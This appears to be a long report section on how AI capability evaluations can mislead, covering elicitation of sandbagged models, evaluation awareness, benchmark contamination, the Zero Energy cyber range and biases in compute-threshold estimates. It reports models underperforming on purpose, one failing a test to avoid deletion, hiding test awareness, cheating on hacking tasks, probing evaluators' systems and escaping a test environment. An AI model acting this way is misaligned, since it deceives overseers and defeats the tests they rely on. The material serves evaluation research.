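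Fine-tuning can elicit more ability because it changes the model itself. Researchers measure how much ability a method recovers by testing it on models with a known hidden ability. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), two standard ways to create *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, are instructing a model to do badly and training in a password lock of the kind described earlier. The recovery rate is the share of the gap between the model's sandbagged and full performance that an elicitation method closes.

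Recent studies mostly report high recovery of hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to match honest answering. The method recovered 90% to 101% of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning. On locked models that other researchers had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports full recovery in three models, each with two kinds of lock.

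Elicitation that recovers only part of a model's capability can still leave a test negative. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks but only 10% when locked, and evaluators treat a score of at least 50% as showing the capability. A method that closes 94% of the gap raises the score to 57%, a positive result. A method that closes 44% raises it to only 32%, and the evaluators would wrongly report that the model lacks the capability.

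Which method works also depends on the task. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes experiments in which prompting alone recovered hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, one of the locked models showed its ability only after fine-tuning.

There is further evidence that such locks are unusually easy to undo, so these recovery rates probably overstate how well elicitation would work on other models. In *A Causal Model*, giving locked models internal data stored from a wrong password worked as well as giving them data from the right one, and data from part of a password recovered part of the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which also succeeded with fine-tuning, cautions that a model may be harder to elicit if it underperforms because of goals it developed itself. The study fine-tuned its sandbagging models from a single base model,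 and its ten test models and one testing team were too few to estimate detection rates.

### When elicitation gives an upper bound

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out what evaluators have to assume before they can treat their best result as an upper bound. One danger is that other people will get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Redwood thinks evaluators can assess this danger by comparing their own labour and skills with those of likely attackers. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would outmatch terrorists who work alone.

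That comparison holds only for current techniques. A developer can repeat the evaluation when techniques improve, provided that nobody has stolen or published the model. Redwood doubts that any developer could match what the whole machine-learning research community would achieve over time. This is a serious problem for estimates of T, because T depends on what future techniques could elicit as well as current ones. A negative result could justify releasing a model this year and still lead to a wrong estimate of T.

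The model itself may also do more in real use than it did in the test. Evaluators often start with a "helpful-only" version, which its developer has trained to carry out any request. They can list reasons a model might underperform, such as reluctance to cause harm or a habit of imitating people, and argue that this training has removed them. That argument is plausible for a habit that affects many tasks, but it fails if the model holds back only on a few important ones, since the training may never have covered those.

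Fine-tuning on the dangerous task is a more direct remedy. It gives an upper bound only if the model holds back on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, this lowers its training score, and training then corrects the behaviour. Redwood thinks a few examples could teach a model not to hold back, just as a few are enough to stop a model refusing requests, because the lesson is simple. The high recovery rates on locked models support this view.

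Any of those assumptions can fail, though. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back only on a task in the test half, such as colluding with another model, training never corrects it. Training on human demonstrations may also teach a model to work in a way that suits it badly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, so imitating people might have made them worse. If developers train by trial and error instead, a model can avoid its best strategies, so training never reinforces them.

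### Models that hold back

Mahran argues that evaluators who observe only a model's behaviour can never establish that it lacks an ability unless they assume it cooperates. Suppose an evaluator shows a model two programs, one with a security flaw and one without, and asks whether each is safe. A model that can't tell them apart has to give the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong. A model that can tell them apart may answer correctly, but it may also give the same answer for both.

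Mahran writes a model's behaviour as β = E∘P, where P groups inputs that the model can't tell apart and E chooses a reply for each group. The model must therefore reply in the same way to all inputs in a group. If a strong model B draws every distinction that a weaker model C draws, there is a map h from B's groups to C's, and B can reproduce C's behaviour exactly by using the reply rule E_C∘h. An evaluator who sees only the replies then can't tell B from C, no matter how many questions they ask or how hard they are, so a failure proves inability only if the model would have passed whenever it could.

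The proof shows that a perfect imitation is possible, but finding one could be very hard because B would need to know how C answers each question, including C's mistakes. The proof also covers only a fixed model, so fine-tuning, which changes the model, can expose hidden abilities that questioning alone would miss. Adding random noise to the model's weights can do the same. In experiments that Mahran discusses, researchers told models to underperform and then added noise. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it did much damage to the ability.

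It is less clear how often models deliberately underperform without being told to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models could sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they had tried to do so spontaneously. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a policy research institute, describes a less clear-cut case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The prospect of deletion gave the model a reason to fail that capability tests don't usually provide.

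### Awareness of being tested

A model that holds back only during tests has to recognise them, and recent models often do, though they don't always reveal it. According to IAPS, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

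Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic examined the internal activity of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during behavioural audits and judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave little indication of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour.

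Two experiments tested how models' behaviour changed with what they were told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and tested one scenario. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI and found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate, in opposite directions for the correct purpose and a false one. All six models also did worse on the safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if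 they were behaving well only for the test.

Both experiments measured how models choose to behave, so a change in cheating doesn't show how much a hacking or biology score would change. Capability evaluators could use the same design, varying what they tell a model about the purpose of a test while keeping the tasks the same. A drop in the score would reveal some of the ability that the original test missed. No drop would be weaker evidence, because the model might recognise the test whatever they told it. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI models, expects such recognition to get harder to detect, since more capable models will probably be better at concealing it.

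## What a successful test shows, and how it can mislead

A model can fail a test on purpose, but it can pass only if it has the ability or the test has a loophole. Checking a positive result therefore mostly means looking for loopholes.

### Why better elicitation cannot undo a success

Let q(e) again be the rate at which a model succeeds under elicitation method e, and suppose that a model has the capability if it reaches some required rate r under at least one method. Reaching r under a single method then proves that the model has the capability. Trying more methods can raise the best rate found so far but can't lower it.

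Evaluators still need more than one success to estimate the success rate well. One success in 20 attempts gives a lower 95% confidence limit of only 0.26% on that rate. Nine successes in 20, the invented result for the large model, give a limit of about 26%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy give a limit of 78%, since a model with a lower success rate would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time.

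Limits from successes, like those from failures, apply only to the network tested, but this matters less for a success. Breaking into one network with strong security is enough to show that a model can break into some such network, while showing that it can't break into any would take evidence about all of them.

A successful test proves only that the model can do the task under the conditions of the successful attempts, such as the tools it had, its budget, any human help and its starting position. If a report leaves these out, readers may assume the model faced harder conditions than it did.

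### How far each result should move the odds

A positive result multiplies the odds that a model has a capability by sensitivity/(1 − specificity). A negative result multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. The table applies these formulas to two invented tests, starting from even odds.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Odds after a positive | Odds after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.98 | Multiplied by 30 (97% likely) | Multiplied by 0.41 (29% likely) |
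| 0.95 | 0.7 | Multiplied by 3.2 (76% likely) | Divided by 14 (7% likely) |

A positive on the first test nearly settles the question, while a negative leaves it open. The reverse is true of the second test. For a test with sensitivity s and specificity c, a positive is stronger evidence than a negative if s/(1 − c) is larger than c/(1 − s), which is the same as s(1 − s) > c(1 − c). If the test does better than chance (s + c > 1), this holds exactly when c is greater than s, meaning that the test is better at avoiding false alarms than at finding capabilities.

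A cyber range probably resembles the first test, since a weak model is unlikely to complete a long attack by luck. A virology quiz resembles the second if it is used to judge whether a model could help someone make a virus. Nearly any model that could help would pass the quiz, but so would many that couldn't.

Developers have relied on quizzes in this way. In an essay for the evaluation group METR, Luca Righetti, a co-author of the wet-lab trial, explains that companies could once help rule out biological risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was beating 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The benchmarks could no longer help rule out risk, and high scores were much weaker evidence of danger than the earlier low scores had been of safety.

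How much a positive result shows depends heavily on the test's false-positive rate. If the first test's specificity fell from 0.98 to 0.9, a positive would multiply the odds that a model has the capability by 6 instead of 30, while a negative would multiply them by 0.44 instead of 0.41. The starting odds matter too. Someone who gave a small model a 5% chance of having the capability should raise that to only about 61% after one positive on the first test, which is a good reason to repeat the test before announcing a surprisingly low threshold.

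### Cheating

A model can pass a test by cheating, even if it lacks the capability being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a task's goal through an unintended shortcut that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Every model AISI checked on its capture-the-flag hacking tasks tried to cheat some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods strongly influence the behaviour.

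An attempt to cheat produces a false positive only if it works and nobody notices. AISI's staff read transcripts for all the capability evaluations the institute publishes, and know of no successful cheating in those results. They can't rely on the models to disclose cheating, because models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI also used a second language model to search for cheating, but treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because that model may miss cases.

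This checking takes time, and some results remain unreliable even afterward. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also expects more capable models to find ways of cheating that are harder to detect. If that happens, specificity will fall for the models whose positive results matter most.

AISI once misconfigured a hacking task so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed, but if it had retrieved an answer, the results would have shown a pass on an impossible task. Evaluators could deliberately include impossible tasks to measure how often cheating produces false positives, since any pass on one is a false positive. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 2%, they would need 149 independent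 impossible tasks without a pass.

Cheating on a hacking test may take real skill. If a model breaks into the evaluator's own servers to copy an answer, evaluators should reject the original result, because the model hasn't shown the skill that the task was designed to test. They should also report the break-in as evidence of a different capability, which may be more worrying.

### Leaked answers

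A model may also pass because it saw the solution during training. This is harder to spot in a transcript, since a remembered answer can look like one the model worked out. Evaluators can reduce the risk by testing the model on problems published after its training data was collected.

noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's release, reports a large gap between old and new problems. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on software flaws, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Leaked solutions could explain the drop, though the newer flaws may simply be harder. Even if leaks explain all of it, a score of 39.0% is still evidence that the model can exploit recent flaws. The leaks would have exaggerated the rate without inventing the ability. They would change the conclusion about threshold compute only if the required rate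 lay between the two scores. With a pass mark of 50%, for instance, the old benchmark would give T ≤ C and the new one would give a negative.

Repeating a test doesn't expose a leaked solution. If false positives were pure chance, two passes on the first test in the table would multiply the odds that the model is capable by 30 × 30 = 900. But if one incapable model in 100 has seen the solution and passes every time, no number of repeats can multiply the odds by more than 100. A useful reproduction needs a new task, preferably from a different team.

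### Zero Energy and its conditions

A genuine success can also mislead if the test was easier than the real-world task. Zero Energy shows why the conditions matter. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login for the company's Windows systems. It had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research section. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

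The count of successes is reliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. The lower confidence limit on its success rate is 76% for 11 out of 11, or 66% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. The models are also unlikely to have relied on remembered solutions, because they developed new techniques, tested hypotheses and built their own tools.

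However, the conditions were easier than those a real attacker might face. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team watched the network, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

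The models had more access than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers.

The result therefore gives T ≤ C for taking over a small, well-secured but unwatched network from a favourable starting position. It doesn't give that bound for a network with active defenders, who would have many hours to notice the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of the same test, so the extra access wasn't enough on its own, but the Astra models may still have needed it. AISI could find out by fixing the router and rerunning the test. If the models then failed, the original bound would still hold, but readers would know how much it depended on the router.

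Other conditions probably lowered the result, if anything. According to Zorz, AISI thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve performance. The disabled safeguards matter mainly for judging the risk from the public version. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tests on real products make it less likely that the result was a quirk of one simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy therefore did not show that it was unable to hack in general,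 and GPT-6 Astra's successes there did not extend to all harder challenges.

### From the proxy task to the harm

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends reading an AI evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. A test can have a specificity of 0.98 for the skill it measures and a much lower specificity for the harm people worry about.

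The difference is clearest in biology. On the computer-based problems that Zhang studied, novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet, and beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. These results do not establish that AI helps novices make a virus, which also requires laboratory work. The trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the non-profit Active Site, tested laboratory work directly and found no such gain. The completion rate for the core workflow with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it.

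The trial does exclude some large effects. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey, taken before the results came out, of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 27% of participants would finish with AI and 12% without. At 27%, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have finished, but only four did. With four completions, the upper 95% limit on the completion rate with AI is about 13%. The results also put the gain from AI below about seven percentage points, much less than the 15 forecast.

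But the forecasters also expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval (0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore contradicts their forecast of how many novices would succeed, but not their forecast of the relative increase from AI. That ratio matters if many people might attempt the work, because doubling even a small success rate doubles the number who succeed.

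With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed such an effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If its significance test has the usual 5% false-positive rate, the lack of a significant difference multiplies the odds that there was a doubling rather than no effect by 0.64/0.95, or about 0.67. An initial 50% probability would therefore fall to 40% for a doubling and 22% for a tripling. A significant result would have been much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that there was a doubling by about seven.

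Hong and colleagues later pooled all five laboratory tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. The model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches the earlier interval's by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The core workflow had only nine completions, too few to establish whether AI helped with it. Its raw ratio was below one, but the model's estimate was 1.32.

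The AI group's progress through the tasks also suggests some benefit. In the cell-culture task, its members succeeded about six days earlier on average, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts 17 steps rather than 22, with the AI group ahead at 16, and describes the results as a positive but not statistically significant trend.

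### Replies to the trial

People disagree about what held the novices back. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that text can't teach. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users became less confident during the trial that the models were helping them.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, argue that bad advice explains part of the failure. They examined molecular cloning, in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and join them by a suitable method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) produced the correct DNA, which seemed to indicate poor laboratory skills.

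The participants' notebooks, however, showed that many had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right fragments and a workable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes among those 29 would make the success rate for the practical step as high as 41%. The true rate for all participants could be lower, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, choosing fragments is a task for a computer. Newer models give better advice and cope better with poorly written questions, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger benefit.

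Righetti also writes in the essay for METR that many users may be slow to learn what a model can do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could analyse pictures of failed experiments. However, participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. That comparison wasn't randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

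Neither reply makes the result positive. Righetti considers the trial very informative and says it led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. But it tested only one threat, an untrained person working alone. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with teams of experts, though such teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable.

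The trial is even harder to use as a bound on T. Participants could switch between models from three companies, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial. Even if the negative result were certain, we could not attribute it to a single recipe or amount of training compute.

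## From published results to intervals on training compute, and the bias in them

Published evaluations seldom mention training compute. They report that a model passed a test, failed it, or came too close for the developer to be sure. Estimating T requires converting these results into bounds, which is impossible for some of them, such as those of the wet-lab trial. For the rest, the bounds depend on the rules used to code the results, and different rules can produce different thresholds from the same reports.

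### Coding rules

Let T_e be the least compute at which a recipe yields a model that passes when evaluators use elicitation method e, and let T be the lowest T_e over all possible methods. If a model trained with compute C passes under method e, then T_e ≤ C, so T ≤ C as well. If the model fails, then T_e > C, but this doesn't bound T unless the evaluators can show that T_e is close to T.

| Published finding at compute C | Code |
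|---|---|
| Success, reproduced on a new task | T ≤ C |
| Failure with elicitation method e | T_e > C |
| Developer "cannot rule out" the capability | No bound |
| Success that nobody has reproduced | No bound yet |
| Success through cheating or a leaked answer | No bound |
| Failure with safeguards switched on | No useful bound |
| Result from people using several models | No bound |

Runs in which a model cheats are easy to misclassify. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared its new model with competitors on a test of financial analysis. When a competitor's model looked up the reference answers online, Moonshot scored that run as zero. This is a reasonable way to deny credit, but a zero counts as a failure, and nobody knows whether the model would have failed without looking up the answers. Someone estimating T should exclude such runs or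 repeat them with the answers inaccessible.

The pass mark also has to be fixed before anyone sees the scores and be the same for every model. Maier notes that Moonshot reported another benchmark as pass or fail, using a threshold it chose itself, instead of giving the raw score. An analyst who is free to choose the pass mark can often put a model on either side of T.

The rules are stricter for positive results than for negative ones, so the upper end of the interval may stay higher than it needs to be until a second team reproduces a success. The interval still contains T if its other bounds are right, whereas accepting a false positive at a low C would put the upper end below T.

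### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 decision about Claude Opus 4 shows why "cannot rule out" needs its own code. The company assigns safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds protection against sophisticated non-state attackers. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

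Anthropic must apply ASL-3 if a model reaches the capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 was placed under ASL-3 for the second reason, and Anthropic was still working out whether ASL-3 was necessary when it released the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

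Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the release reports that the company could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but did rule out that it needed ASL-4, the next level up. The first finding gives no bound on the compute needed for the ASL-3 capability, while the second gives T_e > C for the more dangerous capabilities that would require ASL-4. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged to be below the ASL-3 threshold, gives T_e > C for the ASL-3 capability.

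The ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 are not enough to record it as a positive and conclude that T ≤ C, because Anthropic said it might remove them if further testing put the model below the threshold. Recording a negative because nobody had demonstrated the capability would be just as wrong.

Leaving out undetermined results also has a drawback, because they are not a random sample. Anthropic says it takes longer to determine a model's status as models approach a threshold. The models nearest to T are therefore the most likely to give no bound, so the interval stays wide where more data would be most useful.

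Anthropic also tested many snapshots of both models, saved at different points in training. Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so the company gave its decision-makers every score that any snapshot achieved. This makes a negative result more convincing because every snapshot has to fall short. Snapshots might also help narrow an interval, since if an early one failed and a later one passed, the capability appeared between them. That would be only a rough guide to T, because a half-trained model differs from one that a developer planned and finished with half the compute.

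### Uncertain or undisclosed compute

The bounds from the Claude models have no numerical values, because Anthropic's account of the models' training describes the data and methods but gives no compute figure. An undisclosed C can still help order models if it is clear which of two used more compute, but a regulator can't use it to set a limit in FLOP.

Outsiders can try to estimate C. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, but according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese news report, it uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, each training token takes about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP. The number of training tokens is missing because Moonshot's announcement gave no information on training data or compute. If the model was trained on 20 to 60 trillion tokens, pre-training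 took between 1.2 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

Total training compute also includes post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 that received substantially more post-training compute, but doesn't give the amount. If post-training added between 10% and 100% of the pre-training figure, the total would be between 1.4 × 10^25 and 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

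A cautious analyst uses whichever end of this range gives the weaker bound. A positive result for K3.1 Pro would give T ≤ 7.5 × 10^25, and a negative result would give T_e > 1.4 × 10^25. Using a central estimate for both would make the interval look more precise than it is.

Central estimates also cause a less obvious error. The upper end of an interval comes from the smallest model with a positive result, and when compute figures are uncertain, the model that looks smallest is often one whose compute has been underestimated. Suppose five models that pass a test all used 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders estimate each figure with a typical error of a factor of two. The lowest of the five estimates will be about 2.2 times too low on average. Likewise, if five models that fail all used the same compute, the highest estimate will be about 2.2 times too high on average. Random errors in C can therefore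 narrow the interval from both ends, or even put its lower end above its upper end.

Differences in counting rules shift every figure in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the bias. Epoch AI adds up pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU's AI Act includes. Even for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case in which synthetic data accounted for about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, this choice changes log₁₀ C by only about 0.1. Distillation matters far more, because counting the teacher's training compute would make DistilBERT's C about 34 times as large.

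### How missed capabilities raise the apparent threshold

Even with exact figures for C, treating T_e as T biases the estimate upwards. Suppose a test detects the capability only in models somewhat larger than the smallest capable one, so that it is positive when

log₁₀ C ≥ log₁₀ T + g.

Here g is the elicitation gap measured in powers of ten of training compute. The condition is the same as C ≥ T × 10^g, so the threshold the evaluators see is too high by a factor of 10^g.

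For an invented recipe with a true threshold of T = 10^24.6 and g = 0.5, the apparent threshold is 10^25.1, about 3.2 times the true one. The developer trains models of four sizes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Has the capability? | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | No | Negative |
| 10^24.5 | No | Negative |
| 10^25 | Yes | Negative |
| 10^25.5 | Yes | Positive |

The evaluators report that T lies between 10^25 and 10^25.5, but a perfect test would have correctly put it between 10^24.5 and 10^25. A regulator who capped training compute at 10^25, the amount used to train the largest "safe" model, would allow runs up to 2.5 times as large as T.

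The positive result at 10^25.5 still gives a correct, though loose, upper bound, but the negative result at 10^25 gives a false lower bound.

Testing more sizes would make this worse. With models spaced 0.1 apart on the log scale, the evaluators would report that T lies between 10^25 and 10^25.1, and even the lower end of this narrow interval is 2.5 times T. The interval misses T whenever one of the tested sizes falls within the gap, where models have the capability but the test doesn't detect it. If the sizes are a distance d apart on the log scale and their position relative to T is random, the probability of this is g/d when g is smaller than d and 1 when g is larger. With g = 0.5, models a factor of ten apart would give a wrong interval half the time, and coarser spacing would reduce that rate only by making the interval wider.

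If evaluators can defend an upper limit G on the gap, they can code a negative as T > C/10^G. With G = 0.5, the failure at 10^25 gives T > 10^24.5, which is true. If better elicitation can improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, as AISI estimates, a cautious G would be 1.3, and the same failure would give only T > 10^23.7.

A developer that rules out a capability only when a model falls well short of the pass mark, as Anthropic's policy requires, gets some of this protection automatically. Suppose the invented developer's safety margin is also equivalent to 0.5 on the log scale, so that it rules out the capability only for models below 10^24.6. The model at 10^25 would then move from "negative" to "cannot rule out", and the reported interval would run from 10^24.5 to 10^25.5, which contains T. Recording that undetermined result as a negative would reintroduce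 the error.

Real gaps probably differ between models. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats detection as probabilistic. It places tests on a scale of increasing danger, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test detects something. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k along the scale, a model d units past a threshold still looks safe with probability e^(−kd), and the estimate is on average about 1/k below the true level.

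To apply this to the invented recipe, suppose danger rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in compute, and k is 2, which again makes the average shortfall 0.5. The model at 10^25 is 0.4 units past the threshold, so it looks safe with probability e^(−0.8), or 45%. The model at 10^25.5 looks safe with probability 17%, in which case all four results are negative and the evaluators report a threshold above 10^25.5. The random gap produces a wrong interval 45% of the time, while the fixed gap of the same average size produced one every time, but the error from the random gap is sometimes larger.

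Bova and colleagues also simulate evaluators who have few tests for the most dangerous capabilities. In one scenario, the detection rate drops to 0.1 shortly above the danger threshold, and the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to about 40%. The rates are illustrative, but g could well grow with model size if evaluators don't develop harder tests fast enough.

### Other sources of bias

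Missed capabilities are only one source of bias in an estimate of T. The others affect different ends of the interval.

| Source of bias | Effect on estimated T | Part of the interval affected |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only the largest models | Up | Upper end stays too high |
| Old models standing in for current ones | Up | Lower end too high |
| Weak settings in published studies | Up | Lower end too high |
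| Compute needs fall between test and use | Up | Both ends too high for new recipes |
| Proxy tasks easier than the real harm | Down | Upper end too low |
| Contaminated tests | Down | Upper end too low |

Developers concentrate their testing on their largest models. Anthropic's policy, for instance, requires comprehensive evaluations before the release of frontier models. If the invented developer tested only its model at 10^25.5, it would learn that T ≤ 10^25.5. This bound is correct but almost eight times T, so anyone who took the smallest known success as the threshold would overestimate it by that factor. Tests on smaller models could lower the bound but not raise it.

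Academic studies have the opposite problem, since they often test models well behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* measures this gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among 12,668 papers, the median study used a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. *Frontier Lag* had to infer most test dates because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave one. In the 746 scored papers that did, the median gap was 3.52 points.

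If an old model fails and the analyst records that model's own training compute, the result is a fair observation about an old training recipe. Bias can arise when a study describes the failure as a limit of "AI", as about half of abstracts do by the audit's estimate, because a reader may then attribute the failure to the best current model. If the model that failed was trained with 10^24 FLOP and the reader assumes 10^25.5, the supposed lower bound will be about 32 times too high.

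Weak settings make g larger. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models reported whether this feature was on. Someone coding the other papers can't tell how strong the elicitation was. The audit doesn't show that their findings would change with a better model or better settings, so it shows only that this bias is possible.

Even an accurate estimate goes out of date as the compute needed for a capability falls. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports Moonshot's statement that design and training changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as its predecessor. If that gain applied fully to the invented capability, T would fall from 10^24.6 to 10^24.2, and a cap set at the old threshold would be 2.5 times too high for the new recipe.

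But a general gain in efficiency does not necessarily lower every threshold equally. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them at hacking in an independent British test. An analyst who adjusted a hacking threshold by the general gain might lower it too far.

One of the two biases that push the estimate down comes from proxy tasks that are easier than the real harm. A model trained with compute C may pass such a task before it can cause the harm, which leads the analyst to conclude wrongly that the threshold T is at most C. Failures on an easy proxy are still informative, as they were on the early biology benchmarks.

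Contamination also produces positives that are too low, but less predictably. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. Even one such false pass can lower the upper end of the interval a lot, because the smallest positive sets it. If each of ten incapable models independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 40% chance of at least one.

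### The net bias

An easy proxy can offset the bias from weak elicitation. If the proxy turns positive at a level of compute h powers of ten too low, the apparent threshold is T × 10^(g − h), which is too high when g is larger than h and too low when g is smaller.

Suppose the invented recipe has g = 0.5 as before, but the evaluators use a proxy with h = 0.8. The apparent threshold is now 10^24.3. The model at 10^24 fails and the other three pass, so the evaluators report that T lies between 10^24 and 10^24.5. This time the interval is entirely below T. A cap at the compute of the largest model that failed would be a quarter of T, which would prevent the capability but also prohibit some training runs that could not have produced it.

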